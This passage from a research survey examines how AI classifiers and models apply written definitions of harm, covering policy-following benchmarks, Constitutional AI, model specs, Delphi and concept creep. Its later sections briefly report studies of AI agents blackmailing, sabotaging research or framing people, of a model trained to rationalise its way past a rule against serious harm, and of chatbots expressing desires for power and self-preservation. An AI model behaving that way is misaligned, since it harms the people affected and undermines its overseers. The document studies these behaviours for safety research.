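DynaGuard-8B's F1 on DynaBench, however, is only seven points higher than a classifier would get by flagging every conversation. The precision, recall and accuracy figures in *AdaGuard* (2026) imply that about 49% of the test conversations contain a violation, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of about 66%. *AdaGuard* also reports newer results on the benchmark, including an F1 of 81.3% for GPT-5.2. DynaGuard-8B did worst on policies that require factual knowledge, where its error rate was 73%, and on rules with several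 clauses, where it was 61%.

### Whether the policy changed the verdict

A classifier can score well on new policies without following them if the policies mostly forbid things it would have flagged anyway. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested for this in *LPG* by taking content that violated a policy and deleting from the policy only the rule it broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B gave that verdict in 36% of cases. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering.

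A model that approves nearly everything would also score well on this test, and Qwen3-4B without reasoning missed many violations even with the full policy. It is fairer to compare DynaGuard with the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, because their F1 scores with the full policy were almost the same (57% and 55%). A tendency to approve content is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between 36% and 82%. When Li and colleagues removed every rule, DynaGuard called almost everything safe. It seems to have learned that a list of rules means there may be a violation, but to have judged the content with little regard to which rules were listed. Some of its "unsafe" verdicts may have been right if another rule overlapped with the deleted one. But reordering the rules, which should change nothing, also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%.

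*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this another way, by keeping the image fixed and changing the policy. For example, one policy might allow nudity in medical teaching material, while a family-safety policy blocks it everywhere. Three AI models recorded what each image contained, and a fixed rule determined the correct verdict under each policy. The benchmark has 2,000 test items based on 265 images, and nearly all the images are acceptable under some policies but not others.

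Its main score pairs an image with two policies, one that allows it and one that blocks it, and counts the pair as correct only if the classifier gives the right verdict under both. A classifier that ignored the policy would score 0%, since it would get one verdict wrong in every pair, and one that guessed at random would average 25%. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6%, so the policy hardly affected its verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 50.6%. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guard, had a respectable F1 of 59.2% but a pair score of only 3.2%, so a classifier can do fairly well on an ordinary accuracy measure and still rarely get both verdicts right.

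Song and colleagues' own model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 72.1%. They trained it on matched pairs and penalized it whenever its "unsafe" score wasn't clearly higher under the blocking policy than under the permissive one. The same base model without this training scored 4.8%. Reasoning at length improved the Qwen3.5 models that lacked this training but made the specially trained model worse, so it isn't a reliable fix. The training also didn't carry over fully to new definitions. The model's accuracy was 86% on the kinds of policy it had trained on and 70% on policies held back from training, where people reached 90% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%.

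*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to text. Its training set gives the same post opposite labels under different policies, from very permissive to very strict, so no single concept of harm can fit all the labels. On hate speech, under policies the model had not seen, CoPE reached an F1 of 91%, against 87% for GPT-4o and 74% for Llama Guard 3. On harassment, CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o 30%. Every post that GPT-4o flagged as harassment was a true violation, but it caught only 17% of the violations, as one would expect if it applied a narrower concept of harassment than the policies did. Chakrabarti and Willner work for Zentropi, which makes CoPE. The unseen policies were mostly variations on topics from training.

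A more radical test replaces a policy's familiar concepts with invented ones. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue that many DynaBench rules, such as a ban on emojis, test instruction-following more than safety judgment. Their benchmark pairs 1,000 conversations with safety policies of about 20 rules each, and the model must identify exactly which rules each conversation violates. At the first level, each rule stands alone. At the second, some rules create exceptions or extra conditions for others. The third level keeps the structure of the second but uses invented concepts that the policy itself defines. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, identified the exact set of violated rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

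The fall from 35.3% to 12.9% suggests that much of the model's success with ordinary policies depends on word meanings it had already learned. Part of the drop may reflect the extra work of learning new terms, and an exact match on 20 rules is a strict standard. Still, a designer who gives "harm" an unusual technical meaning in the query should expect the model to apply it less reliably than a definition close to ordinary usage.

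### Open texture

Even a model that always followed the policy would face cases that the policy doesn't settle. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958, a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart distinguished the core of a word's meaning, where its application is obvious, from a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he described general rules as having an "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, meaning that cases can arise that a rule's wording doesn't settle, however carefully someone drafts it.

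Hart gave two reasons for this. The drafters cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aim is therefore partly unsettled. They wanted a quiet park, but they never weighed quiet against a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car. When a child brings one to the park, someone has to choose between the two, and that choice makes the rule's purpose more definite. Asking what the drafters meant doesn't help if they had no view on the matter.

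Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that purpose matters even in apparently clear cases. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out.

A written definition of harm has the same open texture. "Needs hospital treatment" clearly covers a customer with acute poisoning, but less clearly covers one whom a doctor keeps in overnight purely as a precaution. A court can settle such a case in public and give reasons that bind later courts. A policy-reading classifier settles it at once, for that query, using its learned concepts, and its designers may never notice that there was a choice to make. Longer definitions help with cases somebody has anticipated, but new technologies and new kinds of injury will produce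 others. Open texture is therefore one way distribution shift affects a written definition.

### How far models disagree about the same rule

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) give an example of an AI system filling such a gap. They told GPT-4 that it controlled a lift and must obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. GPT-4 had received news that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, and a couple who seemed not to know asked to go to the lobby. It locked them in the lift to protect them, but later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there risked more harm than good. Both decisions had some basis in the same rule.

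To measure how common such disagreement is, He and colleagues took 56 rules from the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, a document Anthropic uses in training and not as a query. They asked five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

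These numbers probably overstate the disagreement about what the rules mean. One dissenter out of five is enough to count as disagreement, and most conversations have little to do with most of the rules. For example, one model may classify a reply about a spreadsheet as "clearly recognizing" a right to equality because nothing in it denies the right, while another may not because nothing affirms it. This ambiguity is real, but it concerns whether a rule applies at all, which a definition can settle fairly easily.

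Instructions on how to read a rule reduced the disagreement between models. He and colleagues adapted twelve such instructions from legal practice, including one to read the words narrowly and one to read them broadly in light of their purpose, and tested them on the five rules that had divided the models most. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. The improvement varied, and only a few of the twelve instructions helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Without an instruction, the models tended to read rules broadly, but most of them read a few rules more narrowly, including the rule against toxicity, racism, sexism "and other forms of harm". A designer who leaves "harm" undefined in a query therefore can't count on the model to read it as broadly as it reads most rules.

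Rewording the rules had a larger effect. Here He and colleagues had a single judge model read each rule under all twelve instructions. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 bit when they split evenly. A second model proposed revisions, and the researchers looked for ones that lowered the entropy. For a rule on minimising long-term risks for humanity, average entropy on 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.337 to 0.016 after the revision asked the reply to "prioritize actions that reduce" such risks. It fell by 72% to 92% for the four other rules. Because only one model judged the conversations, the result doesn't show that different models would agree about the new wording.

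Making a rule clearer can also change its meaning. Another rule originally required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the revision required them not to "promote or condone" these things. The revision resolves the spreadsheet case, where a reply has no reason to mention torture, but it also permits a neutral answer about torture that the original might have forbidden. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change of meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. Models can also agree on a wrong answer, as everyone does in the case of the water utility's toxic process.

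### From judging text to forecasting injury

Nearly all of these tests cover content that already exists. A classifier can check whether a reply offered a discount by reading the reply, but to answer a harm query it must predict what will happen if an action goes ahead. Even *RePolicy*, which evaluates the behaviour of AI agents and so is closer to a guardrail's task, uses records of what the agents did.

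The difference affects which definitions researchers can test. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out policies that would require a classifier to judge whether a claim is true or what its author intended, and kept only policies clear enough to give nearly the same labels when reworded. These choices are sensible for studying whether a model follows a text, but they exclude most of what makes the water utility's proposals difficult. The proposal for a cheaper treatment contains no alarming language and does not mention lead. A classifier could interpret "a customer needs hospital treatment within 30 days" correctly and still approve a poisonous change because it lacks the necessary knowledge of chemistry. DynaGuard's high error rate on policies that need factual knowledge shows the same weakness on a smaller scale.

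These classifiers also return a verdict of VIOLATION or SAFE, which a guardrail cannot compare with its rejection threshold. Some can attach a confidence score, but a 90% confidence that a text breaks a policy is not a 90% probability that somebody will be hurt. The experiments measure how often a classifier's verdicts agree with labels assigned by people, AI models or fixed rules. This can show that a classifier departs from its own concept of harm when a policy requires it, but not that it detects injuries that were missed when the labels were assigned.

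A guardrail could use two models. The predictive model would forecast what an action will do to the customers, and a policy reader would judge whether each forecast outcome falls under the written definition. The experiments on changed policies are good evidence about the policy reader's task. But the policy reader would judge only the outcomes it is given, so if the forecast for the new additive leaves out kidney injury, the policy reader would not consider it.

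## One general principle against a list of specific ones: the Constitutional AI experiment

A classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard receives its written policy with every query. Developers can also use written principles during training, so that the model no longer needs to see them afterwards. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such training works better with a list of specific bad behaviours or with a vague instruction to do what is best for humanity. The experiment, run at Anthropic, used models that are now several generations old, but it is still the closest thing to a controlled comparison between a written definition of harm and deference to the model's own concept.

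### How Constitutional AI works

Developers often train a chatbot on human judgments. People choose the better of two answers, and a second model, the preference model, learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers for harmfulness. This feedback model receives a question, two answers and a written principle, and gives the probability that each answer is better under that principle. The preference model learns from these probabilities, so nobody has to label harmful answers by hand. Anthropic calls the set of principles a constitution.

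### The two constitutions

The specific constitution covered five traits that a chatbot might express: desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and risk, and insistence on having its own identity. For each trait, it had four principles, such as "Which of these responses indicates less of a desire for power and control?"

Kundu and colleagues sum up the general constitution as "do what's best for humanity". They wrote nine versions of this principle, and the feedback model received one at random for each comparison. In one version, the model judges which answer is "less existentially risky for the human race". In another, it judges which answer shows a preference for avoiding "any harm to humanity", with "harm" left undefined.

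They used the two constitutions to train three kinds of preference model:

| Preference model | Questions in the training data | Principles behind the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trait model | 98,777, on the five traits | 20 specific ones |
| Matched general model | The same questions and answers | Nine versions of the general one |
| Broad general model | 97,706, on a wider range of traits | Nine versions of the general one |

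Only the principles can explain a difference between the trait model and the matched general model, because everything else in their training was the same.

The comparison tests reliance on the model's own concept of harm because the general constitution never mentions power or self-replication. The feedback model will prefer an answer in which a chatbot has no wish to copy itself only if it already associates such wishes with danger to people. The principle therefore depends on what the model has learned about words like "humanity", "risk" and "harm".

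The experiment didn't defer completely to the model, though. Each query included worked examples of the labelling task, which can convey a concept without defining it. Several of the nine versions also contrast the good of humanity with the AI system's own interests, which nearly names self-preservation. The specific constitution also relied on the feedback model's knowledge. One of its principles requires the model to judge which answer best fits the philosopher Derek Parfit's views on identity, but doesn't explain those views. Two others seem to conflict, since one favours belief in the continuity of identity and the other favours answers that don't imply a persistent identity.

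### Where each constitution did better

Kundu and colleagues first tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, covering the five traits and related ones such as a wish not to be shut down. Most questions had one harmless answer and one risky one, and a model's score was the share of questions on which it rated the harmless answer higher. The trait model did slightly better on average, though the general models nearly matched it on some traits. The general models did worst on self-identity, preferring the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, not far above chance. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is only tenuously connected to the good of humanity. If so, the specific list helped most where the feedback model could not easily connect the behaviour to the general principle.

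The preference models ranged from 6.4 billion to 175 billion parameters, and the general constitution seemed to work only with the largest. The feedback model, which interpreted the constitution, had 175 billion parameters throughout. The smaller preference models evidently failed to learn its judgments, but the experiment doesn't show whether a smaller feedback model could have made them.

The general constitution also discouraged many behaviours outside the original five traits, including a desire for wealth and expressions of narcissism and psychopathy, though it failed to discourage neuroticism. The trait model also generalised to these behaviours, so a specific list can teach a model more than what is on the list.

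The two constitutions differed more on ordinary harmfulness, such as toxic language or advice on breaking the law, which neither named. The test used 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful one. Both kinds of general model did better than the trait model. At 175 billion parameters, the broad general model also beat a preference model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Trait models became less accurate on this test at the sizes where they became good at spotting the five traits, so training on a narrow list may have made them worse at recognizing other harms.

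### Training chatbots on the general principle

Kundu and colleagues then used preference models to train three chatbots by reinforcement learning, all from the same starting point. The first chatbot's reward came from the general preference model alone. The second's came from a version of that model that had also learned from human judgments of helpfulness. The third's combined helpfulness with Anthropic's 2022 constitution, which targets conventional harms. None of the rewards used the list of five traits, so this stage doesn't directly compare the two constitutions from the first stage.

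Crowdworkers rated the chatbot trained on the general principle and helpfulness about as helpful as the one trained on the 2022 constitution, and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less desire for things like power and survival when asked 65 questions that an earlier chatbot had repeatedly answered badly. The chatbot trained without helpfulness data became evasive after about 250 training steps and began many answers with phrases like "I am not designed to".

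Whether that evasive chatbot was the least harmful of the three depended on the measure. Crowdworkers were told to penalise evasion when both answers were harmless, and the chatbot's harmlessness rating from them eventually fell. A separate model, which predicted human ratings of harmful conversations on a scale from 0 to 4, gave it the best score. The experiment relied on a model's judgment of what is good for humanity, but the researchers still had to decide what counted as "harmless" when they wrote the crowdworkers' instructions.

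### Whose concept of harm the experiment measured

These results show that a large model's learned concept can replace a list for many purposes, but they are much weaker evidence that the concept is right. The feedback model and the preference models all started as language models trained on large bodies of text, and language models also wrote most of the trait questions. The trait model itself scored the chatbots' answers to the 65 questions. If these models shared a mistaken idea of harm, it could affect both the training labels and the scores, and nobody would see a discrepancy.

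The crowdworkers' judgments are a more independent check, but they measure what people call harmful. The 500 test pairs include only cases where four people agreed, so a concept of harm that merely matched public opinion would do well on them.

The task is also easier than a guardrail's in two ways. First, Kundu and colleagues studied what chatbots say they want, without inferring that the chatbots want anything, whereas a guardrail has to predict what an action will do. Second, the feedback model only has to choose the better of two answers. It could correctly rank two dangerous actions without recognising that both are dangerous enough for a guardrail to reject.

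Kundu and colleagues themselves see a "potentially huge problem" in leaving the interpretation of the principle to AI systems. They expect that interpretation to vary with culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that developers may struggle to detect the resulting bias before deployment. Writing a specific list doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to choose principles, notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely models trained with Constitutional AI follow individual principles in their constitutions.

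### How Anthropic and OpenAI justify their current documents

Anthropic now uses a much longer constitution than either of those in the experiment, but still relies heavily on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), published in January, describes two broad ways to guide a model, giving it clear rules or cultivating good judgment, and mostly takes the second because rules can fail to anticipate a situation. It compares Claude to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgment without a rigid checklist. It also explains Anthropic's reasoning, in the hope that Claude will understand and ideally agree with it. According to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026), the company uses the document in training to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. Ranking responses was also the feedback model's job in 2023.

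The document keeps a few fixed prohibitions, which Anthropic calls hard constraints. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counts seven, including a ban on helping to create weapons of mass destruction. A fixed rule makes most sense for harms like this, where a single mistake could be catastrophic and a clever user might argue a model out of a more flexible judgment. Lawfare also counts at least fourteen values that Claude must weigh against each other, and objects that they reflect a Western, educated and rich part of the world.

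OpenAI puts more weight on rules and their order of authority. The goals in its *Model Spec* (2025) are to serve users and developers, prevent serious harm, and protect the company from legal and reputational damage. Because these goals can conflict, OpenAI tells the model to follow a chain of command. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the company's instructions come first, then developers', then users'. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines, but only within OpenAI's fixed rules. OpenAI justifies this as giving people control over the model while keeping its limits clear.

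OpenAI has also developed deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches a model the text of safety specifications and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The written definition can then influence each answer, though the model has to recall it instead of reading it in the query. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models don't yet fully reflect the document.

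In practice, both companies combine rules with judgment. Later experiments give some evidence about which parts of the mix carry over to new situations.

### Whether reasons help

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied scenarios that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

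Kutasov and colleagues got equally good results by training on a smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This is better evidence of generalisation, because giving advice is quite different from facing the temptation oneself. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant section of the written constitution, and when the researchers left out that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of scenarios. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

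These experiments compare good behaviour alone with good behaviour plus an explanation, so they don't show how a general principle compares with specific rules. The explanations could well have helped by making the training examples richer.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that had the same five rules and differed only in the reasons given for them. One of the rules forbids helping anyone to cause serious harm. The first constitution gave no reasons, the second stated that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

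The original gpt-oss-20b answered 8% of such requests harmfully before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models with a constitution had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the original. The reason given for the rules made little difference. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm became harmful about as slowly, so the rule doesn't seem to explain the delay.

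In 92% of the trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. One model described a home-made blade as "just a small weapon", and another treated credit card fraud as acceptable because it threatened nobody's life. In effect, the reward had trained the models to interpret "serious harm" more narrowly.

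The result is weaker evidence against giving reasons in general. Loyalty to America is an odd reason for avoiding harm, and a model might generalise better from a reason about the people who would get hurt. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model per constitution. They contrast their finding with *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), in which Li, Wichers and colleagues found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules.

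### Rules that the examples never demonstrated

A list of rules is more useful if a model can learn some of them from a description alone. Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), using an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading ships under a charter with seven clauses. They first trained the model on documents describing all seven clauses, then on examples demonstrating only five.

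The model learned those five clauses almost perfectly but followed the other two only 53% of the time. A control model that had never read about the charter followed them 19% of the time. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the researchers removed demonstrations of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

This was a hard test, because the clauses are rather arbitrary. One of them, for example, breaks ties between crews by choosing the crew that has waited longest since its last job. Nobody could infer that rule from the rest of the charter, whereas a model that understands why lead poisoning is harmful has some basis for judging mercury. The result is therefore a reason for caution about arbitrary details in a written definition, more than about definitions that match a concept the model already has.

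Baines and colleagues also found that a small amount of contrary training could outweigh what the model had read. When following the charter and minimising cost led to the same choice in every training example, a model that had read about the charter followed it in 90% of cases where the two conflicted. When 2% of the examples (164 of 8,192) favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, the figure fell to 13%. Yet the two versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation. Designers therefore can't check a guardrail's concept of harm just by asking the model to explain it, since its explanation may stay the same while its decisions change.

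### General values and their side effects

Training on broad values can improve a model's behavior beyond the training examples. In Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers at OpenAI trained a model on 15 general traits, including honesty, fairness and caution about irreversible damage. Examples of these traits made up only 5% of its reinforcement learning. The model beat a baseline trained with the same amount of computation on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built independently. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

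In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including ones for deception and for cheating on coding tasks. Although the traits were general, each training example came with specific written criteria for grading the response, so the result is not evidence that a general word works without a definition. The study also had no comparison group trained on a list of narrow rules.

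Designers would like to know in advance what else a model will learn when they train it on a value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's January constitution and trained a separate model on each of 49 of them. They then measured how training on each value changed the model's behaviour on the others.

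Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted how far training on one carried over to the other, with a correlation of only 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the two values was a much better predictor, but the correlation was still a moderate 0.45, which leaves many side effects unexplained. This suggests that what a model learns from even a carefully written value depends on associations that are not visible in the text.

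## Delphi: a model trained on what people judge to be wrong

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, first described Delphi, a model they trained on 1.7 million verdicts about everyday situations. Unlike the feedback model in Constitutional AI, which received a short written principle, Delphi received none, so its concept of wrongdoing comes from what people have called wrong. Delphi judges bad manners as well as harm, but it is the clearest case of a model learning a moral concept from human verdicts.

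### How Delphi learned

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls the collection of verdicts the Commonsense Norm Bank. It combines four existing datasets, and most of the verdicts came from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States.

About 1.2 million of the examples describe a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news". Delphi has to classify the situation as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and add a short comment such as "it's bad". For the other 478,000, it has to predict whether society in general would agree with a moral statement. Delphi started from a Google language model with 11 billion parameters that had already had extra training on common-sense questions.

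Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8% of examples outside its training set. Without worked examples, GPT-4 scored 79.5% and GPT-3 scored 60.2%. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of its training examples, which suggests the underlying model had already learned much of what it needed from ordinary text.

Delphi can also account for context. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. A written rule against killing animals would need an exception that covered the second case but not the third. Delphi was 16 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3 on 259 situations that Jiang and colleagues built by adding context in this way.

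### Where Delphi goes wrong

Small changes in wording can alter Delphi's verdicts. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it rejected only 0.2%. The first wording is ambiguous, because someone could reject it as a description of how the world treats poor people while believing they should have the right. A harm query could be ambiguous in the same way without its designers noticing.

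The rejected statements also show bias. Delphi rejected 6.1% of the statements about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, but none of those about gender or sexual orientation. Its judgments also fit some cultures much better than others. For example, it labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

Other verdicts are odd. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Jiang and colleagues write that unusual questions, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", can lead Delphi to make mistakes that people rarely make.

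The mistakes about genocide and about poor people probably have different causes. Hardly any crowdworker would approve of genocide, so Delphi has failed to learn their view, and more examples should help. The mistakes about poor people may come from a prejudice that many crowdworkers share, in which case more verdicts from the same people will reinforce it. The accuracy score of 92.8% cannot reveal a shared prejudice, because it measures agreement with the crowdworkers' answers.

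Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they asked crowdworkers to correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from its public demonstration, many of them about race and gender. Training on the corrections reduced the share of human-rights statements that Delphi rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%.

The second remedy combined Delphi with ten written principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill". The system splits a question into parts, judges them using Delphi and the principles, and looks for the overall answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged trick questions and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. Some of that fall may not be a real loss, because the score also drops when a principle correctly overrides a popular prejudice.

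### What Delphi describes

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of what certain people think. They take the idea from John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers could look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later argued that general principles must also correct those judgements, and Jiang and colleagues say Delphi supplies only the first half of this method. They do not endorse every verdict in the Norm Bank, and say Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority on how to behave.

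*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the first Delphi paper, argues that the training method limits what such a model can learn. Write sₙ for a situation and jₙ for a person's judgement of it. Training adjusts the model to maximise

Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

which is the total log-probability it gives to the recorded judgements. A model that did this perfectly would return the range of answers one would get by polling the people who supplied the data. The critics conclude that nobody should expect it to do more than mimic those people, or to acquire a general sense of ethics.

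The two sides agree about most of this. They disagree more about whether it is wise to build a system that answers "it's wrong" when the evidence is that American crowdworkers would say so. In Scientist AI's terminology, the Norm Bank consists of communication acts, but Delphi's answers omit who made the judgments.

The critics' argument applies most strongly to a model that learns from verdicts alone. Delphi's underlying model had also learned facts about the world, and probably relies on them when it labels throwing a metal ball "dangerous". It might recognise a danger that no crowdworker had judged. But where crowdworkers are wrong about a danger, training on their verdicts rewards the model for repeating the error.

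### What a label of "harmful" measures

A single label such as "harmful" also hides disagreement among the people who assign it. *DICES Dataset* (2023) preserves that disagreement by collecting over 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, or about 1,900 per conversation. The raters came from a demographically balanced pool. They assessed five categories, including harm, bias and misinformation (*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, 2024). *DICES Dataset* modelled how ratings varied with demographics but could not yet separate sincere differences of belief from careless rating, poor task design and unclear items.

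Even if every rating were sincere, the share of people who call something harmful would not be the probability that it injures anyone. A model trained to predict that share would have the concept of harm that follows what people call harmful. That concept led the water utility's guardrail to block the harmless additive that people feared and allow the one that damages the kidneys.

### How words for harm have widened

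A poll's result also depends on when it is taken. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of comment moderation, distinguishes two kinds of drift. In "virtual" drift, the incoming comments X change, for example because people invent new insults. In "real" drift, moderators begin to judge the same kind of comment differently, so the probability of a label given the comment, p(y|X), changes.

Models can have trouble with new language even when nobody's standards have changed. *Hatevolution* (2025) compared models' hate-speech labels for pairs of sentences in which one sentence contained a recently coined word or a new sense of an old one. The label changed in about 5% to 7% of cases, depending on the type of new word. A real change in standards is harder to deal with because the correct label is in dispute.

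The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) gives the example of bullying. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone less powerful. Its meaning later spread "horizontally" to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or sending abuse online, and "vertically" to milder behaviour, such as a single or unintentional act.

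Researchers have looked for both kinds of creep in large collections of text. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) measures horizontal creep by turning each sentence containing a word into a vector and calculating how much the vectors differ on average. A larger difference means people use the word in more varied contexts. *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology* (Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam, 2019) used earlier methods on psychology abstracts from 1980 to 2019. It examined "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma", and found evidence that several had broadened.

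Tests of vertical creep measure the emotional severity of nearby words. *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology* (Baes, Vylomova and colleagues) applied such a test to 825,628 abstracts and found that "trauma" had moved into less severe contexts between 1970 and 2017. In *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?*, Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023) expected the same of those two words but found that both had moved into more severe contexts, in psychology abstracts and in general American texts. In the abstracts, for example, "disorder" and "symptom" had become more common near "anxiety". This result also exposes a weakness of the method, because if people start to describe ordinary worry in clinical language, the severity score rises even though the word now covers something milder.

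A better test is to apply different definitions to the same cases. Haslam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders. It found that the criteria had not generally loosened between 1980 and 2013, although some diagnoses, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had expanded.

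Critics have also questioned what concept creep is. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* (Kitsik, 2025) describes it as a change in practice that need not change a term's meaning. People use the term to point out more kinds of problem and accept it when others do so. Another objection is that Haslam's first examples were mostly concerns of the political left, but *Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right* found similar widening in categories that matter to conservatives. These studies concern particular kinds of harm, so they are only indirect evidence about the word "harm" in a query.

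### People widen a category when its members become rare

People can widen a category without learning anything new. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 people a series of 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The effect persisted in further experiments when the researchers warned people about the change, told them to be consistent and paid them for being consistent. When blue dots became more common, people narrowed the range of colors they called blue.

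The last of their seven studies used moral judgements. Eighty-four students acted as ethics reviewers and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. For half of the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would actually cause itching.

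Later experiments have found the effect in some settings but not others. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor review studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. They also describe a 2022 experiment by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rarer category included more extreme examples. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that most research on visual search has found the opposite effect, with people missing more targets when targets are rare. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a listing on a site for planning replications, still includes a request for new tests of the original result.

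The effect matters if developers retrain a guardrail on human labels. A successful guardrail makes harmful proposals rare, so its reviewers might start to label borderline proposals as harmful. Retraining on those labels would make the guardrail stricter even though the proposals were no more dangerous than before.

The model's own learning could create the opposite bias. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. In a later test with the same imbalance, it recognised nearly every member of the common category but only 61% of the rare one. The network was far simpler than a language model, so this result may not carry over, but developers cannot assume the two biases will cancel out.

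### A discovery or a change of meaning

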